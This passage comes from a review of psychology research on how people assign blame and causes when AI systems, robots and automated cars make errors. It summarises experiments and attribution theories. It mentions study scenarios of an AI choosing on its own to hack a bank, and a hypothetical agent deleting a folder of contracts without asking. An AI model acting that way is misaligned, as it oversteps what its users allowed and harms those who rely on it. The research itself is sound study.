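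The AI's autonomy therefore explains much of the disagreement between this view and the view that people blame the system. The lending stories did not say how much the AI could decide, and participants apparently assumed it was very little, whereas the bank story said that the AI had made the decision. People may well blame the user when a summariser makes a mistake with text the user pasted in, but blame the system when an agent makes one after a day of choosing its own steps. The bank story is an extreme case, though, because hacking a bank is a deliberate wrong. Dropping a "not" is a slip, and people may not think about who "chose" it.

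### When the human was supposed to be watching

Many systems act on their own while a human supervises, so both can fail at once. After the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, the company said that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white side of the tractor-trailer". Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for them. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) took such cases as a sign that people might be too quick to blame the human.

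They tested this with stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and the other monitored, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved. In those cases, participants faulted the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points out of 100, while being human raised it by only about 2, too little to be reliable.

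In other stories, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They also blamed a machine less when its partner was a human than when it was another machine, even though it behaved the same way in both cases. A machine that steered scored 68 with a machine partner and 57.2 with a human one, while a machine that monitored scored 68 and 53.4.

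These ratings average answers about blame with answers about causal responsibility, so they can't show whether participants changed their explanation of the crash or only their view of who deserved blame. They also combine ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer. Participants therefore blamed both less and blamed the person in the seat, rather than shifting blame from the car to the manufacturer.

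Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated vehicles than for human drivers, but their stories had a single driver. A machine can evidently get more blame than a human when it drives alone and less when it shares the car with one. Supervision may explain the difference. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

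People also seem to focus on the human who deals with them directly. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan their university courses with a simulated adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Either an AI assistant then flagged the mistake, automatically or at the adviser's request, or the adviser had no AI and corrected it alone. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but did not trust the AI more for catching it.

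This is only indirect evidence for the view, because the adviser made the mistakes and deserved the loss of trust. But it suggests that when people depend on an expert, they judge the expert and treat the AI as part of the background. In a direct test, the AI would make the mistake and the adviser would pass it on.

Other studies of shared work support the opposite conclusion. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about decisions that a human and an AI had made together. They varied whether participants took the perspective of the person involved or of an observer, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Overall, participants tended to assign more responsibility to the AI.

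This only partly conflicts with the lending studies, because Brailsford and colleagues compared the AI with its human partner, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared humans who had an AI partner with humans who had a human partner. Both patterns appeared in the first lending study, where participants took more responsibility when they worked with an AI but still gave the AI slightly more than half. In the other three studies, the human who worked with an AI got more than half, so some disagreement remains. The kind of decision may explain this, since a loan officer has formal duties that a person using an everyday AI system does not.

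People's beliefs about machines also matter. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026), 48 people judged flawed work by a human analyst and an AI system. Those who believed more strongly that automation is perfect blamed the analyst less and the AI more. People who considered themselves AI experts also blamed the AI more after the failure. Because the study had so few participants, it offers little more than a reason to measure such beliefs in larger studies.

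### Developers and firms

A user usually has less influence over a system's faults than the company that built it does. Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment added the developer to the bank story. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had learned in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly.

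Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. When Brown had ordered the hack, they rated him at 85.7 as a cause, the developer at 77.9 and the AI at 54.3. When the AI had chosen the hack itself, they rated the developer at 81.8, the AI at 73.3 and Brown at 38.1. They also blamed the developer more than the AI in both versions, by 14 points when the AI had chosen the hack.

Adding a careless developer lowered the rating of Brown, the user, from 50.9, but did not significantly lower the AI's. Brown's rating fell even though the new version gave people an extra reason to fault him, since he had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping. Participants therefore regarded both the AI and its developer as causes, and excused the user. That counts against the strongest form of this view, in which the humans behind a system replace it in people's explanations. However,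 the developer in the story had clearly behaved badly, and people may give less thought to a developer who did everything right.

Studies of real products and publicised failures have mixed results. In Belanche and colleagues' hotel experiment, guests held the hotel more responsible when a robot had served them badly. In *Exploring How Users Attribute Responsibilities Across Different Stakeholders in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen, Tsai and Yuan (2024) asked 1,173 people how responsible the companies, the developers and the AI were for normal and abnormal recommendations on YouTube Kids. According to Carro and Lagnado, people held the AI more accountable.

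In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system used in hiring, along with its developer and its user. Some explained in their own words that nobody should blame the AI, because humans program and use it. This is very close to seeing the AI as a constrained implementer. Participants also did not blame the AI more when it gave an unfair explanation based on the applicant's gender. The paper suggests that people's ideas about what AI systems are may matter more than how harmful or unfair a decision was.

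These ideas may also help explain why the consumers in *When Algorithms Fail* forgave algorithms more readily than humans, since it makes little sense to resent something that could not have meant harm.

Under American tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, an AI system can't be a defendant or pay a victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how jurors might handle that rule. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which a scammer used a cloned voice. Participants first learned that legal fault depends on whether someone took too little care, whether the harm would have happened without them and whether they could have foreseen it. They then divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.

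Even with the AI on the list, 64% of the mock jurors blamed only people and companies, as this view predicts. However, they were judging legal fault after training that mostly described human failings, and a juror could think the AI malfunctioned badly without finding it legally at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Participants who had blamed the AI often moved some of its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed it. This happened in between 27% and 73% of such cases, depending on the method of calculation. In the kidnapping case, the victims could be faulted because the wife's TikTok videos had made the voice cloning possible and her husband had not checked whether the call was genuine.

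Nguyen and colleagues compare this to what the researcher Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the human nearest to an automated system takes more than their share of the responsibility for its failure. The result also matters for interpreting other studies, because if a questionnaire doesn't offer the AI as an answer, people who blame the AI will have to blame somebody else and will appear to support this view when they don't.

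### The user as a cause

Users have a reason to blame the machine for errors they helped to produce. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested this with real conversations instead of stories. In the study, 342 Chinese undergraduates answered 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. A third worked alone. The rest gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. Half of this second group also had to reflect before finalising their answer, for example by writing down their own reason for it. ChatGPT's final recommendation was wrong about a third of the time.

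After learning whether they were right, students rated from 1 to 7 how much the result was due to each of four causes: their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined these ratings into an index of self-serving attribution, which rises when students credit themselves for right answers and blame the AI or the task for wrong ones. The index was 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who also reflected. After wrong answers, students who had not reflected blamed the AI's advice about half a point more than those who had.

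Ren interprets this as a bias that reflection reduces, but some of the students may have been right to blame ChatGPT. Those who could use it as they liked accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 39.7% of those who reflected. Bad advice therefore contributed to more of the first group's mistakes, giving them better grounds for blaming it. The index can't distinguish an excuse from an accurate explanation. Both averages are also small for a measure based on differences between 7-point ratings.

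When a student accepts wrong advice from an AI, the AI's error may be the main cause of the wrong answer, but the student may still be responsible for not checking the advice. When students in such a study rate what the outcome was "due to", they could be rating either cause or responsibility.

Users may also blame themselves, as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did when they took more responsibility alongside an AI than alongside a colleague. With a language model, users can easily do this by deciding that they worded the request badly. If the user of the summariser typed "shorten this as much as possible", she may conclude that her instruction invited the error.

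In Weiner's terms, the locus of this cause depends on whether she is judging the summariser or herself. Her wording is external to the summariser, so blaming it explains the error by the situation. The wording is also internal to her, and she could have changed it, so she may feel guilty or foolish about the error and not tell anyone. Whether she expects the error to happen again depends on whether she thinks she can write a better request.

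Ren's experiment could not detect this kind of self-blame because Ren wrote the standard request that began every conversation, and the questionnaire did not ask about its wording. Carro and Lagnado's bank story comes closer to testing it. Brown's prompt, "Generate money quickly," is a poor one because it doesn't say that the money should be legal. Participants rated both his causal role and his blame at about 50 out of 100, although he had not asked for a crime and the story stressed that the AI had chosen to commit one.

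Observers thus seem willing to see a vague request as a substantial cause of what an AI does in response. It is unclear how much of that rating is due to the vagueness, because no version of the story had Brown limit the request to legal means. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same error after a careful prompt and after a careless one. They would also need to ask the person who wrote the prompt, who may be more defensive or more ashamed than an observer.

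## The view that people judge human-like AI as they judge people

According to this view, people explain the mistakes of any AI system that seems human enough as they normally explain each other's, by pointing to character, and they carry over their usual biases, including the correspondence bias. Suppose the vendor of the contract summariser gives it a first name and a friendly voice, and it says "I've read this carefully" before producing a summary that leaves out the "not". A user might call it careless, or even dishonest, since it had claimed to be careful.

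### Computers as social actors

The view goes back to work by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford University in the 1990s. In a review of their book *The Media Equation*, Paul Dourish wrote that their "unusual thesis" was "that people treat computers as social actors". In their best-known experiment, people worked with a computer and then answered questions about its performance. They gave kinder answers when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one across the room or on paper, much as people are polite to each other's faces.

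Participants in related experiments favoured computers on their own team and applied gender stereotypes to computers, even though, according to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), they denied that computers deserved such treatment. Nass and Moon concluded in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people respond this way out of mindless habit, and not because of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, mind or intentions to something that is not human. Other researchers give anthropomorphism a larger role. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) describes Lombard and Xu's compromise, that people sometimes respond automatically and sometimes consciously imagine human qualities in a machine that has few of them.

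This disagreement affects how researchers should study AI errors. If the responses are mindless, a user may snap "pay attention!" at a chatbot, then deny that a chatbot can pay attention when a questionnaire gives them a moment to think. Most of the evidence on AI errors comes from questionnaires, so it could miss such reactions.

The original experiments may also be a poor guide to current systems. They mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot may remember a user for months. Heyselaar (2023) argues in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory no longer holds for the desktop computers that inspired it. If people stopped treating desktop computers socially as they got used to them, the same could happen with chatbots.

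### When people see a mind in a machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out a theory of when people anthropomorphise in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They predict that people do so more in three circumstances:

- Knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit. Eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's research.
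- People want to understand and predict what something will do. Waytz discusses this motive at length in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*.
- People lack a sense of connection to other humans.

The second circumstance is especially relevant to errors. Users have no reason to wonder what a summariser is thinking while it works well, but when it unexpectedly drops a "not", they may look for an explanation, and a motive is one possibility. An error could therefore make a system seem more human.

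People who see a mind in something can also explain its errors in more ways. When a pocket calculator gives a wrong answer, people can say little about it except that it is broken, but a person who gives a wrong answer may have been incapable, lazy, dishonest or spiteful. If people judge human-like AI as they judge people, they should explain its errors more often by effort, intention and character. On Weiner's theory, they should then also blame the system more, but not necessarily expect more errors.

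### Lack of ability and lack of effort

Weiner found that people tend to pity and help someone who fails for lack of ability, but get angry with someone who fails for lack of effort. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, tested whether this applies to robots. They showed 63 people from a university seven short videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at a task. In one, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. About half the participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way, which suggested a lack of ability. The others saw it grip the giraffe properly and then throw it away, which the researchers meant to look like a lack of effort.

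After each video, participants rated their own reactions and the robot's agency, meaning its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions. The table gives some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Lack of ability | Lack of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Pity | 1.74 | 1.77 |
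| Help | 3.12 | 3.03 |

Only the differences in agency, blame and disappointment were statistically reliable. Participants blamed the robot more when it seemed not to try, as Weiner's theory predicts, but they were not reliably angrier with it or less inclined to help. Even the robot that threw things away scored below the midpoint of the scale for agency and blame.

Throwing a toy across the room also looks more like defiance than a lack of effort, and van der Woerdt and Haselager acknowledge that participants may have seen the robot as playful or stubborn. Participants also found this robot less predictable. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared, and the difference in agency shrank. This could mean that effort had little to do with the result, or that participants saw a mind in the robot because they couldn't predict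 it, a process Epley and colleagues describe.

The experiment found that apparent lack of effort changes judgements of a robot in the direction Weiner predicts. But no participants watched a human drop or throw a toy giraffe, so the experiment can't show whether the effect is as large as it would be for a person. It also can't show that people blame lazy robots without getting as angry as they would with lazy people. Participants showed little anger at the robot, but they might not have been very angry with a human either, since nothing important was at stake.

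### Giving the AI a name and a hobby

A more direct way to test the view is to make an AI seem more human and see whether people blame it more. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe experiments by Malle and colleagues in which participants judged agents shown in drawings of moral dilemmas. Participants blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for breaking a social norm, but blamed a mechanical-looking robot much less.

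In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) used stories about AI systems that did something morally wrong, most adapted from real incidents. In the first of three studies, 180 people each read three stories, such as one about photo software that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions, then divided responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility. But the AI's average share was only 8%, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company.

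People inclined to blame AI may also be inclined to see minds in it, so Joo then varied how the AI was described. In the second study, 163 people read about AI systems that made unfair decisions about vaccines or censored important news. For some of them, the vaccine system was called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and owned a dog. Human details like these raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. The share of responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 5.8% to 10.2% when the story called it Tony and said he played the guitar.

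These results give the view only modest support. The third study's result was just significant on the more lenient one-tailed test. The wording of the vaccine story may also have contributed. Tay "determined the order" in which staff got the vaccine, whereas the AI without a name "was used to determine" it, which makes it sound like somebody's tool rather than the decision-maker. In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, people blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful act, which suggests that this difference matters. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe a similar result by Furlough and colleagues, whose participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human and a non-autonomous one about as much as the surroundings. People may care about autonomy whether or not the machine seems human.

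Joo warns that companies could use a human-like AI as a scapegoat, but people who blamed the AI more did not clearly excuse anyone else. In the third study, the company's share of the blame fell from 29.5% to 23.2%, but the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant less for others. In the second study, participants rated each party separately, and the company's fault rating rose slightly, from 5.63 to 6.04, although this could have been chance.

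### A robot that follows a script

If people carry their biases over to machines, they should hold a robot's behaviour against it even when they know someone else chose that behaviour. Horstmann and Krämer, in *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction*, tested this online with 394 people and the robot Pepper. Participants watched a short film about soil, then took a quiz of deliberately difficult questions, such as "How big are sand grains?" After every two answers, Pepper either praised them warmly or told them how badly they were doing, in recorded videos that participants believed were live. Some had read that the robot decided freely what to say, and others that a programmer had fixed the feedback in advance, leaving the robot no choice.

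Participants held the robot less responsible for its feedback when they thought a programmer had written it. Either way, they mostly held the programmer responsible, as the robot's average responsibility rating was only 1.73 out of 5. But harsh feedback lowered their opinion of the robot's sociability just as much when they believed a programmer had scripted it. Horstmann and Krämer interpret this as the fundamental attribution error, because participants seemed to ignore the script as an explanation for the robot's behavior.

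The lower ratings have simpler explanations. Sociability ratings included whether the robot was warm or cold, and a robot that recites insults is unpleasant to deal with no matter who wrote them. It will also stay unpleasant until someone changes the script. Participants could therefore rate the robot lower without mistaking the cause of its behaviour. They may also have been annoyed because the robot had just insulted them.

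A human comparison group would have been particularly useful here. Jones and Harris expected readers to draw no conclusion about a person who only read out a finished text, and the scripted robot was in that position. If people would excuse a human who read out the same insults, then Horstmann and Krämer found a difference in how people treat robots and humans. Edwards and Edwards, who did include a human speaker, found a difference of this kind. Also, rude feedback is not an error, and people may excuse a wrong answer more readily than an insult.

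### A chatbot that admits its mistake

People often judge each other by what they do after a mistake. Sen and Lee (2026) studied this in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, using conversations instead of stories. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a social chatbot that asked about their day and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from a webpage, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

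The three corrections were about equally effective at changing what participants believed about spinach or sleep. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it, and 4.76 when the webpage did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern.

Participants' comments suggest why. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check its own statements made it seem "more honest", and another thought Drew had believed what it said. A participant in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". These participants explained the same error by Drew's character and intentions, but in opposite ways. Not everyone saw Drew this way, and one participant claimed to feel about it as they did about their pencil eraser.

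Sen and Lee did not measure whether participants thought the error came from dishonesty, ignorance or a fault, so the comments are the only evidence for the honesty explanation. A user who sees Drew as a tool also has a reason to prefer the version that corrects itself, because software that finds its own errors is more useful. The expertise ratings fit this explanation at least as well as the honesty one. Sen and Lee also did not measure trust before the error, so self-correction may only have reduced the loss of trust.

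### Humans and machines in the same situation

The studies of NAO, Pepper and Drew, and Joo's stories, did not include a human doing what the machine did. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. In their study, 44 students played a scout in two simulated military missions. A guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and warned of explosives. In both missions, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained in one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and in the other that it had knowingly taken a dangerous route to save time.

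Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence (concern for their interests) and integrity from 1 to 5. The table shows how the averages changed from just after the explosion to after the explanation.

| Guide and explanation | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, error | 2.3 to 3.1 | 3.1 to 3.8 | 3.0 to 3.8 |
| Robot, error | 2.4 to 2.9 | 3.2 to 3.8 | 3.0 to 3.8 |
| Human, deliberate choice | 2.4 to 2.8 | 3.1 to 2.7 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
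| Robot, deliberate choice | 2.3 to 2.9 | 3.3 to 2.7 | 3.1 to 3.1 |

The human and robot rows are very similar. Students forgave either guide for an honest error and judged either one less benevolent after a deliberate risk. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the same change in explanation had the same effect on judgements of both.

However, only 22 students had each kind of guide, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both guides were also characters in a computer game, and students rated the human guide's human-likeness at only 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot. Kox and colleagues may therefore have found only that people treat two game characters alike. The explanation of the error also included an admission of failure, which made it similar to an apology.

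In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 young Japanese adults played for real money against real partners. Each played a ten-round game against a human, a small robot and a computer. In every round, both players chose whether to ask for more money or leave it to the other, and both lost money if they both asked. All three partners made the same mix of choices in random order. Participants always earned less than 500 yen, which the researchers had falsely told them was the average. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they and their partner had each caused the result, and how responsible each was for it.

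Participants rated the human partner at 4.08 as a cause and both the robot and the computer at 3.42. Relative to themselves, they may have seen the machines as less of a cause than the human, but the evidence for this was weak when the researchers compared all three partners at once. They held the three partners about equally responsible (3.42 for the human, 3.02 for the robot and 3.10 for the computer), and the differences could easily have been due to chance.

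Kawai and colleagues also asked participants what kind of mind they thought each partner had. Participants who thought the robot was better at planning and thinking saw it as less of a cause, while those who thought it had more feelings held it more responsible. The researchers found no such reliable links for the computer and concluded that people reason differently about different partners. That conclusion goes further than the data, because the correlation between feelings and responsibility was 0.34 for the robot and 0.28 for the computer, hardly a difference in a group of 48.

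The result for planning and thinking seems to conflict with van der Woerdt and Haselager's finding that participants blamed the robot more when they saw more agency in it. But those participants watched the robot fail, whereas the players in the game had to work out who was to blame for the poor result. People reason about each other in both ways. If a capable colleague has clearly made a mistake, they think she should have done better, but if it is unclear who made the mistake, they suspect the trainee first. Similarly, a user who thinks the summariser is clever may check the scan first, and blame the summariser more if the scan is clear.

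## The view that the split between character and situation does not fit machines

Most of the studies so far asked people how much an error was due to the system and how much to someone or something around it. On the fourth view, that question doesn't suit machines. A user may know why the summariser dropped the "not" and still be unsure whether to count the cause as part of the summariser.

### Reasons and causes

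Bertram Malle, whose meta-analysis cast doubt on the actor-observer asymmetry, thinks "person or situation?" is the wrong question to start with. On his theory, people first decide whether a behaviour was intentional. They explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons and unintentional behaviour by causes. A man who walks to the shop has a reason for going, but if he trips on the way, people look for a cause, such as a loose paving stone.

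Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder of old contracts to free up disk space. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review by Miller, sets out three ways to explain an intentional act under Malle's theory:

- Reasons are the beliefs and desires behind the decision. The agent wanted more space and thought nobody needed the contracts.
- The causal history of reasons is the background to those beliefs and desires. The developer had trained the agent to finish tasks without asking questions.
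- Enabling factors explain how the act succeeded. The agent had permission to delete files.

If the agent had deleted the folder because it confused two similar file names, people would just give that as the cause.

Reasons for an action are hard to sort into person and situation. "It deleted the folder because the disk was full" seems to be about the disk, while "because it noticed that the disk was full" seems to be about the agent, but both give the same reason and neither mentions a lasting trait. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) classifies explanations partly by this kind of wording, as in "The robot noticed the fuel tank was low". A researcher who counted one version as situational and the other as dispositional would be measuring a difference in grammar.

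Malle's theory is a weaker objection to asking "person or situation?" about slips than about actions an AI seems to choose, like hacking a bank in Carro and Lagnado's story. Few people would think that the summariser meant to drop the "not", so on Malle's theory they would explain the error by causes. Those causes can still lie in the agent, the situation or both, and Malle's scheme for coding explanations sorts them that way.

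### How people explain what robots do

Malle developed his theory for human behaviour. In 2019 he and Maartje de Graaf tested whether it extends to machines by analysing how people explained robots' behaviour in their own words. According to Edwards and Edwards, Malle and de Graaf found that people use the same "conceptual toolbox" for robots as for humans. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar (2025) found that people also attribute purpose to vehicles, which look nothing like a person.

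A person can talk this way without thinking that the machine has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining or predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) points out that, on Dennett's account, a person can take this stance towards a robot without believing that the robot's beliefs really exist.

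In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke gave 90 Swedish-speaking students pictures and short descriptions of eight things that "Ellis" did or experienced in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or lying about having cooked dinner. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each event, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

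The ratings for the human and the robot were mostly similar. Only 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and nine of those concerned goals or dispositions. The table gives the average ratings of five possible causes for the two events that were mishaps.

| Possible cause | Burnt cake, human | Burnt cake, robot | Broken glass, human | Broken glass, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
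| A conscious goal | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| A disposition | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| A temporary state | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| An uncontrollable event | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Something in the surroundings | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Students thought a disposition was a less plausible cause of the robot's mishaps than of the human's. This may not count against the view that people treat a machine's errors as fixed traits, because the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", and Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that students may just have been reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot. Students also rated an uncontrollable event as a slightly less plausible cause for the robot than for the human, so they did not clearly prefer outside causes for the robot.

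The seven causes came from a model of how people explain human behaviour, and none of them was a badly designed gripper or a fault in the program. Dennett calls explaining something by how it was built the "design stance". This is an obvious way to explain a machine's mistake, but students who used it had no good place to record their explanation. That supports the fourth view, though only for questionnaires whose categories come from human psychology.

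The mental state people use to explain a machine's behaviour can also affect how they treat it. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man or woman trying to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball to a different cup while it looked away. About 19% of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. A scale from "the robot" to "the situation" would not have distinguished them from participants who thought Pepper was simply mistaken about the ball, because both explanations refer to a belief inside the robot.

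### When the programming is the character

Edwards and Edwards raise a similar worry about their own experiment, in which participants drew stronger conclusions about a robot's attitude than about a human's. Participants may have fully considered that the robot was assigned its position, but seen its programming as its attitude. If so, they would have understood a question about what it "truly believes" as a question about what its program makes it say. In their words, people may be "social psychologists when interpreting other people and behaviorists when interpreting robots". Behaviourists treat a mental state as a tendency to behave in a certain way, so for them a robot that argues against legalisation opposes it in the only sense a robot can.

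Edwards and Edwards give three reasons not to call the result an error. Participants could not know whether a speaker happened to agree with the assigned position, so they may have guessed right. They could also infer an attitude from a speech without underestimating the influence of situations in general. And a robot presumably has no private opinion that its speech could misrepresent.

This account is plausible, but Edwards and Edwards proposed it after seeing the results and did not ask participants what they meant by a robot's attitude. Researchers could test it by asking participants what the robot would believe if it were later assigned the opposite speech. Those who equate its attitude with its programming should say the attitude would change, while those who think it has a lasting opinion should say it would still oppose legalisation.

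The line between inside and outside is even harder to draw for a product built on a language model. Suppose the summariser dropped the "not" because it had been instructed to keep each clause to six words. If a colleague typed that instruction into the request, it is part of the situation. But the vendor could have put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model that users don't normally see. An engineer judging the model would still call it an outside cause, because the model receives the system prompt as text, just as it receives the colleague's request. But a customer would call it an inside cause, because the system prompt is part of the product she pays for.

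The developer could also have trained the model on thousands of six-word summaries. Other people wrote those summaries, so they came from outside the model, but training adjusted the model to imitate them. The user would see the same error in all three cases.

The boundary between character and situation is blurred for people too, since a strict upbringing can leave an adult with strict habits. But a vendor can give an AI system something like a habit and remove it the same day by editing a paragraph of the system prompt, while an employer can't change a worker's character that quickly.

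### When it is reasonable to blame the system

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that the judgements behind the correspondence bias can be rational. If a light bulb fails to come on during a power cut, nobody should conclude that the bulb is bad. But few situations determine people's behaviour as completely as a power cut determines a bulb's.

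Their example is a museum visitor who leaves a donation while a stern member of staff watches. In their model, the pressure of the situation (*s*) and the visitor's generosity (*d*) add together to give the chance of a donation:

probability of donating = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *d*))

With no pressure (*s* = 0), a visitor with a generosity of 0 donates half the time and a visitor with a generosity of 1 donates 73% of the time. If the watching employee adds 1.5 units of pressure, the second visitor donates 92% of the time.

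An observer who sees a museum visitor donate can use Bayes' rule to infer how generous the visitor is, combining her earlier beliefs about visitors with how likely each kind of visitor was to donate. In an example from Walker and colleagues, visitors' generosity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If a visitor donates under no pressure, the observer should raise her estimate of that visitor's generosity from 0 to 0.39. If the donation box is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway, she should raise it to 0.75. If an employee has just pleaded that the museum may have to close, she should raise it only to 0.08, because almost anyone would have given something. She should leave her estimate unchanged only if the visitor had no choice.

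The same reasoning applies to Jones and Harris's Castro essays. A student who hated Castro might have refused to write in his favour, so even an assigned pro-Castro essay is some evidence that its writer did not hate him. In a 1980 study by Sherman, only about two-thirds of students asked to write in support of a controversial school policy did so. When Walker and colleagues assumed that 88% of neutral students would comply, their model reproduced the pattern in Jones and Harris's data. In the model, compliance must exceed about 98% before an assigned essay gives almost no evidence of its writer's attitude.

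The model also explains a result that the usual account of the bias does not. In a 1982 study by Quattrone, readers learned that an essay's author already held the opinion in it, which was enough to explain the essay. They still inferred that the experimenter had pressed the author to write it. People who always favoured character over situation would not make that inference, but it makes sense if character and situation usually both contribute.

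This shows that such judgements can be rational, but not that they are. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for the model rather than fitting it to the data. They also acknowledge that people could produce the same pattern by making two mistakes, first assuming that the instruction left the writer no choice and then failing to allow for the instruction. They left out the experiments in which busy people made less allowance for the situation, which are some of the best evidence that the process can go wrong.

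The model nevertheless raises the standard for calling a judgement of an AI system biased. Suppose half of all summarisers are good and half are poor, and that a faint scan makes the good ones drop a "not" 20% of the time and the poor ones 60% of the time. A user who sees one such error on a faint scan should raise her estimate of the chance that her summariser is poor from 50% to 75%. She would be right to think less of the summariser even if she knew all about the scan. If the scan were so faint that good and poor summarisers failed equally often, her estimate should stay at 50%.

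But the model does not justify what Edwards and Edwards's participants concluded about the robot. A programmed robot gives whatever speech someone assigns it, so the assignment is about as strong as a situation can be. An observer who followed the model should therefore have inferred less about the robot than about the human, but participants inferred more. They may have been wrong, thought the robot could refuse, or, as Edwards and Edwards propose, meant something different by a robot's beliefs.

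### Better questions about an AI error

People can find out whether an error recurs, and how widely, even when they disagree about whether its cause is inside the system. In Weiner's terms, they can establish a cause's stability when its locus is unclear. The consequences of the six-word limit would depend on where it came from.

| Source of the six-word limit | Where the error can appear | What could stop it |
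|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Any product built on the model | The developer retrains the model |
| The vendor's system prompt | This product, for all its customers | The vendor edits the system prompt |
| The colleague's request | Requests with the same limit | The colleague drops the limit |

A customer and an engineer who disagree about whether the system prompt is "part of the AI" could agree on every entry in its row. A study of AI errors would therefore learn more by asking participants:

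- Why do you think this happened? (in their own words, before they see any list of causes)
- Would the system make the same error if someone gave it the same input again?
- Which other tasks, products or versions would you expect to have the problem?
- How many other systems, or people, would have made this error with this input?
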